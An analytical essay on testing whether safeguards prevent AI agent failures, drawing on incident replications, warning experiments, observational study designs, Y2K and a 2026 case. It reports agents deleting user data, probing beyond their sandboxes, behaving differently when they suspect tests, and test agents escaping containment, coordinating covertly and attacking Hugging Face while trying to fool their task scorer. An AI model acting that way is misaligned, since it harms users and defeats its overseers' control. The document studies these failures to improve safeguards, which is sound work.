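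The 89% figure reflects an easier test than the 32 supported replications. It means that some model can make the reported mistake in a set-up consistent with the report. The 32 are more relevant to deciding whether a current agent needs a safeguard, though the 23 suggestive replications are worth running more times.

Most incident sessions ended without harm, which counts against the claim that the safeguard is strictly necessary to prevent harm in a single session. But some of those sessions are weak counterexamples because the agent may never have encountered the hazard. In one group of replications, instructions planted by an attacker reached the model in only 108 of 166 logged sessions. The other 58 are weak counterexamples, like the deployments in which the agent could only read data.

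The claim can also hold in a particular set-up. When Wang and colleagues ran 15 of the replications another 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna, a clean-up script that reached the user's home directory caused harm in all 30 sessions. Another replication had caused harm in all 3 earlier sessions but did so in only 28 of the 30 new ones, which refuted the strict claim there. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. A company would therefore learn more by testing its own set-up than by looking up a model's average harm rate.

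### Adding a safeguard

The matched control removes the hazard, whereas most safeguards leave it in place and try to stop the harm. A confirmation step doesn't give the tests a different database. To measure the effect of such a safeguard, researchers need the hazard in both versions and the safeguard in only one. In the notation used earlier, the effect is

Pr(harm | do(hazard), do(no safeguard)) − Pr(harm | do(hazard), do(safeguard)).

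If someone could rebuild all 100 invented deployments, they could run two tests. A safeguard-addition test would rerun the 12 unprotected failures with the confirmation step to estimate the probability of necessity. A safeguard-removal test would rerun the 39 protected successes without the step to estimate the probability of sufficiency. Based on the earlier calculation, which assumed a lottery, adding the step should prevent at least 10 or 11 of the 12 failures, while removing it should cause only 7 or 8 of the 39 successes to fail.

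Wang and colleagues added safeguards to about half of their replications. They chose the safeguards from the incident reports or from fixes that companies had made. The totals for the five models are as follows.

| Safeguard | Harmful sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 13% |
| Checks on tools, such as spending caps and limited credentials | 26 of 730 | 3.6% |
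| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | 0% |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 0% |

The first two kinds are not strictly sufficient, because harm occurred with them in place. The last two passed every test, but the 135 sessions with confirmation appear to come from only nine set-ups, each run three times with five models, so they provide much less evidence than 135 independent cases would. Wang and colleagues also found that some safeguards, mainly those that check the form of an action, failed when an attacker achieved the same result in another form.

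The table doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed, because different safeguards protected different replications and nearly half of all replications produced no harm in the main runs even without one. A closer comparison comes from an incident in which an attacker changes a tool after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it applied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which software checked at every use. The hazard was the same in both cases, so the better form of approval very probably prevented the harm.

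The perfect result for confirmation also depends on the simulated user, who approves only what the task asked for and never gets tired or distracted. Lemkin would have had a harder job. SaaStr admits it had never occurred to the team that the two databases were the same, so he might well have said yes if the agent had asked him for permission to run the tests.

Another part of the study resembles a safeguard-removal test. Wang and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, through ten replications of destructive actions with approval prompts skipped. In nine of them, including Replit's, neither agent caused harm in any of its 27 sessions, so the prompts were not strictly necessary there. In the Replit replication, both models asked for permission on their own. In the tenth, both agents lost the user's files every time. The files were stored online,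 and the agents copied the empty placeholders on the computer, then deleted them. Approval prompts might not have helped, since the placeholders also passed the user's own check.

A safeguard can also prevent harm by keeping a model from finishing its work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 40% of its tasks without a safeguard and 26% with confirmation, perhaps because it stopped to wait or because the simulated user refused a step that the task required. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without a safeguard. Confirmation is unlikely to have made them more capable, so the replications with confirmation were probably easier to complete. These figures therefore can't measure how much confirmation reduces task completion. Researchers would need to compare the same tasks with and without it.

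### A warning and a neutral note

A more carefully controlled experiment tested warnings. For each model, Wang and colleagues chose 7 to 11 replications in which the model had caused harm at least twice in three sessions. After every tool output, they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit replication, the note said that the tests drop the production database.

Any extra text might change an agent's behavior, so another version had a placebo note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard.

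| What the experimenters added | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note | 83% to 98% |
| A note naming the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note naming the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| The user's rule, restated | 67% to 80% |

The neutral note changed almost nothing, so the content of the warning must have caused most of the improvement. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded best to the warning, with harm in 1 of 40 sessions. Because the experimenters decided which sessions had the warning, Tian and Pearl's lower bound applies. If we take the measured rates at face value, it implies that the warning would have prevented at least 97% of that model's harmful sessions. For the model that responded least, the bound is no higher than 37%.

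The warning did not fully prevent failures in any model, and restating a rule was much less effective. That fits Lemkin's experience, since SaaStr counted eleven all-caps warnings to the agent before the deletion.

The best result relied on the warning "the tests drop the production database", and anyone who knows enough to write that could give the tests another database instead. The experiment shows that agents often cause harm because they don't understand the hazard, but it doesn't show that a company could have written the right warning before the accident. A fairer test of warnings as a safeguard would use ones written by people or software without knowledge of how the incident ended.

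### Restarting a recorded failure

If a complete record of a failure exists, researchers can get closer to the original event by restarting the run partway through. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), whoever diagnoses a failed run must name one step and propose a different action at that step. The experimenters restore the environment to its exact state before the step, carry out the new action, and let the agent continue alone. They repeat this several times and score the diagnosis by the share of replays that succeed.

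After a step is replaced, the agent chooses every later step afresh, so a success may be due to luck. If the original action leads to success in 40% of replays, a new action with a 50% success rate improves the odds only slightly. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore resamples a step and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts, with a rule to handle the effect of rerunning the later steps. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest replacement that turns a failure into a success and still does so when the agent is rerun.

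Wang and colleagues used a restart of this kind on 208 harmful sessions. They returned to the first harmful step and had the same model choose its action again five times, both with the record unchanged and with single edits to what the model saw. They counted an edit as a remedy if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note did not. At least one edit passed this test in 118 sessions. In 62 of those, two or more edits passed, so the agent needed some remedy but not a particular one.

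In 42 other sessions, the model repeated the harmful step at least 80% of the time, and no edit cut that rate by half, not even a warning immediately before the step. A safeguard that only informs the model would probably have failed in these cases, and one that blocks the action might have been needed. The test covers only one decision, so an agent that avoided the harmful step might still have caused the harm later.

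### Searching for the smallest change

All these experiments begin with a suspected cause or remedy. When there are many candidates and no obvious suspect, researchers can search through them, as Yaacov and colleagues did for their simulated car crashes in four steps.

1. Remove random sets of obstacles, 50 times, and record which removals prevent the crash.
2. Rank each obstacle by the smallest successful set it belongs to.
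3. Return to the original scene and remove obstacles in order of rank until the crash no longer happens.
4. Test subsets of the removed obstacles to find the smallest that is enough.

Unless the shape of the track alone causes the crash, the search must eventually succeed, because removing every obstacle prevents the crash. Yaacov and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 crashes, 100 on each of 15 types of track, with 12 types in a simple simulator and 3 in a more realistic one. They then tried to create similar scenes without the crash by moving only the obstacles that the search had identified. With 400 simulation runs for each crash, this always worked in the simple simulator. In the realistic one it sometimes failed, but less often than either of two rival methods. It also needed smaller changes than the rivals in almost every setting.

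Engineers could adapt this search by adding safeguards to a failed set-up instead of removing obstacles. The four fixes proposed for PocketOS give 16 combinations to test. One run per combination is enough if the same scene always produces the same outcome, as the method assumes, but an AI agent may behave differently each time. If each combination needs 15 runs, testing all 16 takes 240 runs. For the tracks with 19 obstacles, the guided search would need about 1,650 to 35,000 runs instead of 110 to 2,305.

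The smallest change that prevents a failure is also a poor guide to how much protection to install, though searching for it can help explain the failure. Moving an obstacle just far enough to prevent one crash may leave the car a few centimetres from another. Similarly, the smallest set of safeguards that stops an AI agent's recorded failure may not stop a slightly different one.

### From the replica to the real event

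A sound experiment can still provide little evidence about the incident that prompted it, and the reason may be a flaw in the incident report. Wang and colleagues never reproduced the reported failure in 12 of their 108 replications. Seven of these involved destructive actions or cloud systems, and their reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. In three others, agents in safety evaluations had taken a step that nothing in the task called for. The last two depended on hidden instructions that the model recognised as attacks and refused to follow. These results don't show that the 12 reports are false, because the failures might have depended on the missing conversation or an older model.

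Even the successful Replit replication may concern a different mistake. According to SaaStr, the agent saw empty query results, "panicked" and ran destructive commands. In the replication, the agent wipes the data as a side effect of running tests. The panic comes from the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence, but if SaaStr's account is roughly right, the 50% deletion rate is for a different decision from the one in the original incident. Separate databases might prevent both mistakes, while a warning attached to the test program would prevent only the deletion caused by running tests.

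Results can also depend on who builds the replica. Wang and colleagues had a different AI model rebuild 11 of the incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were similar, but 5 of the 11 incidents repeated in one version and not the other. A single replication is therefore weak evidence about any one incident, and two or three independent ones would be much more convincing.

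The choice of model also matters, and reports rarely name the model involved. An agent's transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet was one of the 23 mistakes that only older or weaker models repeated. A safeguard against that mistake might have been necessary at the time but unnecessary for the models tested in 2026. When Wang and colleagues later ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of the replications, it caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models.

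A model can also behave very differently in another setting. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous situations, such as putting items in a fridge when one of them is a Salmonella culture that doesn't belong there. The information that revealed the danger was always available. The models chose the unsafe action in 14% of episodes when they only had to tell an imagined robot what to do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The rate rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while the three proprietary models showed no measurable increase. Someone who tested DeepSeek only in chat would have concluded that it hardly needed a safeguard.

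Alt's results also cast doubt on how widely warnings would work. The models named the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe episodes. Wang and colleagues checked 164 sessions for this and found none in which the agent had named the hazard. A warning can help an agent that hasn't noticed a danger, but it helps much less if the agent has noticed and goes ahead anyway.

Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. In early versions of Alt's experiment, models that met a hazard straight away often became suspicious, so he put one or two ordinary tasks first. Even then, DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion and 39% of those where it didn't. This is only a correlation, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing test awareness affected behaviour by different amounts and in different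 directions across models.

Even with a matched control, an experiment can underestimate a hazard that looks like a trap, because the agent may suspect a test in the incident version and not in the control. The agent's reasoning may not reveal this suspicion, since models can adjust to a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the scenario. Making files and websites more lifelike may therefore help less than choosing a task that somebody would really assign.

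Researchers can make tests less artificial by replaying real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used replays of real conversations to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. In the replays, the models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as in actual use, which was not true of traditional evaluations. OpenAI says the study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Agents that act on the world are harder to replay, because researchers also need the files, accounts and tools as they were at the time.

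## What can be learned when the safeguard cannot be switched off?

Researchers can switch a safeguard off in a simulation, but often can't in real use. A hospital can't ethically remove the human check on an AI agent that orders drugs just to see how many overdoses result. The law may also forbid it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Srivastava and Sah note. Sometimes removal is impossible. A company that rents a model can't undo the developer's safety training, and nobody can rerun a one-off event such as the start of the year 2000.

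The remaining option is to compare cases that happen to have the safeguard with cases that don't. The difference measures the safeguard's effect only if both groups would have failed equally often without it. The earlier calculations assumed that a lottery decided who got the safeguard, which would make the groups alike. When there is no lottery, researchers have to find out why some companies have the safeguard and others don't, and record any confounders, which is what epidemiologists call things that influenced both that choice and the risk of failure.

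### Safeguards go where the risk is

Doctors give heart drugs mainly to people with bad hearts. People who take the drugs may therefore die sooner than people who don't, even if the drugs prolong life. This problem is called confounding by indication because the reason for giving a treatment (the "indication") also affects the outcome. Similarly, a company whose agent can move money is more likely to require a confirmation step than one whose agent drafts newsletters.

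Suppose researchers study another 400 invented deployments, half of them high-risk, and most of the high-risk companies have installed the step.

| | With the step | Without the step |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk deployments | 32 of 160 failed (20%) | 16 of 40 failed (40%) |
| Low-risk deployments | 1 of 40 failed (2.5%) | 8 of 160 failed (5%) |
| All deployments | 33 of 200 failed (16.5%) | 24 of 200 failed (12%) |

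Protected deployments failed more often than unprotected ones overall, but half as often within each risk group. This reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, arose because 80% of the protected deployments were high-risk, compared with 20% of the unprotected ones. The totals alone would misleadingly suggest that the step does harm.

To correct for this, researchers can apply the failure rates within each group to all 400 deployments. If every company had the step, 20% of the 200 high-risk deployments and 2.5% of the 200 low-risk ones would fail, for a total of 45. If none had it, 90 would fail.

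Comparing similarly risky deployments with and without the safeguard works only if researchers know how risky each one was before anyone chose the safeguard. They shouldn't group deployments by something the safeguard changes, such as how many dangerous commands the agent tries, because that could hide part of its effect. If every high-risk company used the safeguard, there would be no high-risk companies without it for comparison. "High-risk" is also a crude label, so the riskiest companies within that group may still be the ones that use the safeguard.

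Confounding can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is, as when the companies that install it are more careful in general. Srivastava and Sah say that companies may test highly automated systems more thoroughly, which would make automation look safer than it is, but suspect that automation discouraged testing at Knight Capital. The eightfold difference among the original 100 deployments could therefore be larger or smaller than the true effect of automation.

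### Designs for comparing cases

In a cohort study, researchers choose a defined group of deployments, record which have the safeguard, and follow them all to see which fail. They can then calculate the failure rate with and without the safeguard, and the difference and ratio between the two rates. When failures are rare, the cohort must be very large. If 1 deployment in 10,000 fails, even a cohort of 10,000 will probably contain only one or two failures.

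Researchers also need to account for when a safeguard was installed. For example, 100 companies might plan to install a useless safeguard after six months. Ten fail before then and never install it. Of the other 90, 9 fail in the next six months. If researchers sort the companies by whether they ever installed the safeguard, they will find that 10% of the installers failed and 100% of the others did. The correct comparison is between the six months before installation, when 10 of 100 companies failed, and the six months after, when 9 of 90 did, which is 10% in both periods.

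A case-control study suits rare failures better. Researchers take the failures and a random sample of the successes, then compare how many in each group had the safeguard. In the original data, the odds of being unprotected are 12 to 1 among the failures and 48 to 39 among the successes, which gives an odds ratio of 9.75. This is larger than the true ratio of failure rates, 8, but the two converge as failures become rarer.

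Both groups must come from the same population and have equally good records. A company that has just lost its database will search its files for missing safeguards much harder than one that hasn't. The design also can't give the failure rates themselves unless someone knows how many deployments there were. It can therefore put a lower limit on the probability of necessity but not on the probability of sufficiency, because the limit on necessity depends only on the ratio of the failure rates if the groups are comparable.

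The simplest design compares the same companies before and after they install the safeguard. This removes confounders that stay constant, such as the type of business, but it assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, which is doubtful when developers keep updating their models. Companies also tend to install safeguards after a failure, which can make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose each company's agents fail in 10% of months, and companies install a useless safeguard right after a failure. All of them had a failure in the month before installation and only 10% have one in the month after, so the safeguard seems to have cut failures by 90%.

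When a safeguard is introduced at different times in different places, the places still waiting can serve as a comparison group. Suppose some countries start requiring human approval in January and others a year later. Over that year, the share of deployments that fail drops from 12% to 5% in the first group and from 10% to 8% in the second, perhaps because models improved. If the first group would also have improved by 2 percentage points without the rule, the rule accounts for the other 5 points of its 7-point drop. Researchers can check this assumption by seeing whether failure rates in the two groups moved together in earlier years. The estimate will be too low if developers respond to the first countries' rule by adding human approval to their products everywhere, because the waiting countries then get it too.

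Sometimes a written rule determines which cases get the safeguard. If a bank requires human review of an AI agent's payments above $10,000, researchers can compare payments just above that limit with payments just below it, because the two groups should be about equally risky. The result applies only near the limit, and it would be invalid if the agent had learned to split large payments to avoid review.

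Srivastava and Sah propose using staggered rules and thresholds of this kind to study AI incidents, but they do not carry out the studies. They estimate that researchers would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in harm.

### A cohort of AI agents

*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) applied the cohort design to AI agents. Its model was the Nurses' Health Study, which linked smoking to strokes among American nurses. Each agent stood in for a person, and its underlying language model for that person's genes. All the agents worked through the same series of data-analysis tasks in a simulated computer environment, keeping a notebook from one task to the next, and software logged everything they did.

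The first cohort had 200 agents built on nine models, with 18 tasks each. The exposure was "curiosity", defined as opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need. It was clear which files each task needed, but nobody had told the agents to leave the others alone. The outcome was "probing", defined as going beyond the folder, for example by searching the system or trying something the environment blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probing in 18%.

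Once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of probing later in that task were 1.96 times those of an agent that had never been curious (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). This odds ratio is adjusted for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was. Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent 25% of the probing (interval 5% to 38%).

In the second cohort, 106 agents each did 20 tasks. The exposure was how often an agent had looked at its data before choosing an analysis, and the outcome was a wrong or missing answer, which occurred in 30% of tasks. Agents that had looked at their data more often on earlier tasks did better on the next one. If every agent had looked as often as the top quarter did, an estimated 7% fewer answers would have been wrong or missing (0% to 14%).

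Jiang and Colditz warn that both preventable fractions depend on causal assumptions that the data can't test, above all that no unmeasured confounder remains. The warning matters here because neither exposure is a safeguard. By these fractions, limiting which files an agent can open might avoid a quarter of the probing. But an agent may open spare files and probe the system for the same reason, perhaps because it is stuck or because of something in its notebook. In that case, locking the files would stop the agent from opening them but wouldn't reduce the probing.

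One result gives some reason to suspect this. Curiosity fell from 32% in the first six tasks to 19% in the later twelve. If it caused a quarter of the probing, we might expect probing to fall by two or three percentage points, but it stayed between 17% and 19%. The estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive, and something else might have increased probing.

Jiang and Colditz observed curiosity rather than assigning it because an agent told to be curious shows only that it is obedient. That is a good reason not to assign curiosity, but it doesn't apply to the remedy, which is locking the spare files. They could lock the files for half of the agents, chosen at random, and see whether those agents probe less.

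### Two ways to state the remaining doubt

When a comparison isn't randomized, researchers can still calculate how wrong it could be. In 1990, the economist Charles Manski showed how to do this by replacing unknown values with the highest and lowest possible ones, which gives upper and lower bounds on the result. Srivastava and Sah recommend these bounds for incidents that nobody reports.

Suppose 10% of the companies in each group of the original 100 deployments (6 of the 60 unprotected and 4 of the 40 protected) never reported their outcomes, and researchers counted them all as free of failure. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from 20% to 30% for unprotected companies and from 2.5% to 12.5% for protected ones. Unprotected companies would still have failed more often, by 7.5 to 27.5 percentage points. If 20% of each group had not reported, the difference would lie between −2.5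 and 37.5 points, and we could no longer tell which group did better.

Manski's method can also treat the counterfactual outcomes as missing data. If no company had the step, there would be the 12 known failures plus 0 to 40 more among the protected companies, for a total of 12 to 52. If every company had it, there would be the 1 known failure plus 0 to 60 more among the unprotected companies, for a total of 1 to 61. Giving the step to all 100 companies could therefore prevent as many as 51 failures or cause as many as 49. This range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, however large the sample, so observational data cannot show whether a safeguard helps without a further assumption.

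The E-value measures how badly the usual assumption, that no important confounder is missing, would have to fail. If an unmeasured factor is *a* times as common in one group as in the other and makes failure *b* times as likely, the largest ratio of failure rates it can produce by itself is

ab/(a + b − 1).

Setting *a* and *b* both equal to E, and the result equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives

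E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 3, E is about 5.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were about 5.4 times as common among unprotected companies and made failure about 5.4 times as likely. If either number were lower, the other would have to be higher. A factor 4 times as common, for instance, would have to make failure at least 9 times as likely.

A confounder of roughly that strength is quite possible when companies choose safeguards based on risk. In the 400 deployments, high risk was 4 times as common among protected companies and made failure 8 times as likely. As a result, a safeguard that halved failures seemed to raise them by 38%.

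The E-value can also make weak evidence look strong. The risk ratio of 8 in the original data has an E-value of 15.5, but that ratio depends on a single protected failure, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 59. The E-value for the lower limit of that interval is only 1.4. The result for curiosity and probing has almost the same lower limit, so a fairly weak hidden influence would be enough to make it compatible with no effect.

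### The year-2000 bug

The largest precaution ever taken against a software failure shows how hard these comparisons are in practice. Programmers had long stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from $200 billion to $500 billion or more, with about $100 billion of it in the United States.

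John Koskinen, who had coordinated the American Y2K effort, said in an interview that month that if work had stopped in early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end" (Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). He said the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened and payroll systems would have stopped.

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted. His main evidence is that those who did little to prepare suffered no serious disruption. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the bug. Many small businesses and schools hadn't prepared either. According to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, people also cite South Korea and Russia as examples.

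Quiggin also thinks the evidence was available in time. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs, and *An echo of Y2K* (2009) reports that none had serious problems. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999. Since no critical system had reportedly failed that year, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. This is too confident because, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected three, which on Gartner's figure would mean an expected five or six more to come. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) also reports a failure in December 1999, when a fault in card machines delayed thousands of British shoppers and retailers.

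Quiggin would have repaired in advance only the few critical systems that must run continuously, and fixed the others if they failed.

Defenders of the Y2K effort reply that the countries weren't comparable. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, points out that poorer countries depended less on computers. Koskinen points out that many of their power and telephone systems used analogue controls that did not use the date. This is confounding by indication, since the countries with the most to lose spent the most. Quiggin accepts the point for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble.

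The late starters also benefited from other people's work. In his interview, Koskinen gives the example of lifts. After about a year of testing, engineers found that the date didn't affect them, so everyone else could stop worrying about them. Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the official advice that each device needed checking, and asks why Australia didn't wait, as Italy did. That is a fair question for any one country, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to test the lifts. The comparison with Italy therefore can't show that the world needed no programme, though it might show that Australia's was unnecessary.

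Some of the supposedly unprotected cases had more protection than it seemed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) suggests that observers underestimated how much countries repaired in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations abroad had set their clocks back, and others had switched to manual operation or had extra staff standing by. Guenier says that large companies in Italy and Spain had certainly not ignored the problem. But he headed Taskforce 2000, which, according to Quiggin, had told travellers in November 1999 to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks. The explanations for Italy's safety mostly came after the fact, and the committee itself found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

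Quiet repairs also hid many failures. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public had heard about almost none of them. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there. Quiggin argues that if companies could repair faults before anyone noticed, then it worked to fix systems only when they failed. He is surely right about a small firm that can write its invoices by hand for a week, but the argument is weaker for a bank with millions of lines of code.

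Better evidence comes from companies that set their clocks forward to test for year 2000 failures. In 1997, Chrysler shut down an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system locked, so nobody could get in or out, and the time clocks needed to pay the workers failed. Without repairs, Chrysler would have had trouble at that plant. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. According to Thomas, 10% of them used dates and 4% of those had a problem, which makes about three faulty controllers. Kraft had to test the controllers to find the few that needed repair.

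These tests avoid the problem of comparing countries, though the best-known examples may be the most dramatic. Los Angeles County reportedly estimated that 60% of its systems would have stopped. For chips built into machines, however, tests in late 1999 predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, compared with the 2% to 3% that experts had projected a year earlier. The evidence supports repairing large financial and administrative systems in advance, but not Koskinen's claim about the end of the world as we knew it. It also doesn't show that most of the money was wasted, because nobody counted how many repaired systems would have failed. Quiggin notes that Australia's 17-page report on its programme, which cost an estimated A$12 billion across the economy, didn't compare costs and benefits.

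### Why successful prevention looks needless

Koskinen complained that people doubted the danger because the repairs had worked. This is called the preparedness paradox, in which a precaution that prevents a disaster also removes the most visible evidence that the disaster was coming. We should expect to see no disaster whether the precaution worked or there was never any danger, so this isn't really a paradox.

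Suppose someone in 1999 saw a 50% chance that Y2K would cause serious disruption in unrepaired systems, and a 90% chance that repairs would prevent it. A quiet New Year in the United States lowers the probability that the danger was real only from 50% to 47%. Quiet in the countries that did little should matter far more. If those countries were equally exposed and unprotected, with only a 5% chance of escaping a real danger, the probability falls from 47% to about 4%. If analogue equipment, borrowed fixes and late repairs gave them a 60% chance of escaping, it falls only to 35%. Most of the argument about Italy is about how likely a country that did little was to escape a real danger.

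*When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes a related imbalance in what people notice. If a radiologist who uses AI to read scans misses a cancer that she would have found unaided, somebody will probably investigate, but hardly anyone reviews a correct diagnosis to ask whether the AI made the difference. Lehner and Yeo assume, purely for illustration, that people notice 80% of such misses and recognize 1% of the cancers found thanks to the AI. In their example, the AI helps her find 2.5 cancers for every one it causes her to miss, but people would notice 32 times as many misses as finds. A confirmation step could be undervalued in the same way if staff remember the urgent repair it delayed and forget the deletions it stopped.

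The paradox can also protect a useless precaution. In *Y2K*, a later post, Quiggin recalls that when nothing happened, "everyone claimed victory". Officials who had spent heavily could credit the spending, whereas anyone who had argued for waiting would have been blamed if there had been a single serious failure. He therefore recommends giving someone the official job of arguing against a popular precaution, and evaluating the precaution properly afterwards. A company could evaluate a confirmation step much more easily if it had written down beforehand how many unwanted deletions it expected the step to stop.

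## What did the inquiries into the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 establish?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for ways to fool the program that scored their tasks.

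The attack left far more evidence than most AI failures do, and it prompted many claims about safeguards. The reliability of each claim depends partly on which evidence its author could examine.

### Three inquiries

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model powered it. Its records could show what the intruders did on its systems, but nothing about OpenAI's safeguards.

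OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The company had the widest access, including to its own logs, training records and staff, and it asked outside advisers to validate key findings. But it was explaining its own failure and had an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test systems.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read this material, although that model had taken part in the attack.

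Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, none of them about the effectiveness of safeguards. They also couldn't run the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and reproduce the behaviour. Testing a safeguard would require the same ability.

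OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but it chose the transcripts by searching for use of the message board or signs of the intrusion. The transcripts are therefore good evidence of why agents joined in, but they provide little evidence of what stopped the others from doing so.

### Ten claims

OpenAI made most of the claims about safeguards. The table gives the evidence for each one and the strongest conclusion that the evidence supports.

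| Safeguard | State in July | Evidence offered | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | In place | OpenAI: logs of repeated escapes | It was not sufficient |
| Several independent controls | Weak | OpenAI: judgement | One layer failed; not "necessary in general" |
| Stopping the tests after early warnings | Missing | OpenAI: dated alerts, judged in hindsight | Would have prevented this attack, or delayed it |
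| Monitoring of agents' reasoning | Missing from these runs | OpenAI: timing, with no method described | Would have given a warning |
| Cutting off the intruders | Effective | Hugging Face: timing; Wijk and colleagues: transcripts | Probably limited the attack |
| Filters against hacking | Switched off | OpenAI: tests of the filters; Wijk and colleagues: judgement | Would have prevented the attack by blocking the test |
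| Instructions and software used in products | Missing | OpenAI: preliminary experiment | Would have limited the attack |
| A second model reviewing risky actions | Missing | OpenAI: preliminary check of recorded runs | Would probably have limited the attack |
| Leaving out impossible tasks | Missing | OpenAI: task counts; Wijk and colleagues: transcripts | Would have limited the attack |
| A rule to use only the intended method | In place | Wijk and colleagues: transcripts | It was not sufficient |

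### Isolation and its repair

OpenAI had denied the agents direct internet access but let them install software through a shared internal service. In June, agents took control of that service. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a shared login and blocked the weaknesses the agents had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through another weakness that OpenAI didn't know about, and later that day they had a new message board.

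This is unusually good evidence about a safeguard, because OpenAI made the repairs and the failure still followed. The agents had more than one route out, but an investigator who had studied only the events of June might have concluded that blocking those weaknesses would keep them in.

OpenAI concludes that no single control should ever count as fully robust, and its logs support that. It also says that every security objective "must" have several overlapping, independent controls. One escape can't show that this is always necessary. Testing the claim would require counting how many evaluations that relied on a single control ended without an escape.

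Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The failed repairs of early July are consistent with this view. But OpenAI had patched an existing service under time pressure, so the repairs provide little evidence about whether a sandbox with no shared services would contain agents.

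### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the shared service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. OpenAI says only that, in hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

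OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face on or after 7 July, so it would not have launched them if it had kept the tests stopped after 5 July. The probability of necessity is therefore close to 100% for this attack. But OpenAI would presumably have restarted the tests at some point, and unless it had found the unknown weakness by then, the pause might only have delayed a similar attack. Stopping the run of 27 June would probably have achieved less, since OpenAI could have launched the July runs anyway.

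Action in May might also have helped by making the research model less inclined to escape. OpenAI trained the model while agents could use a message board and reach the internet. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure and had sometimes earned rewards for it. Nobody has tested whether closing these opportunities earlier would have made a difference. According to The Decoder, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

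### An alarm and the people who receive it

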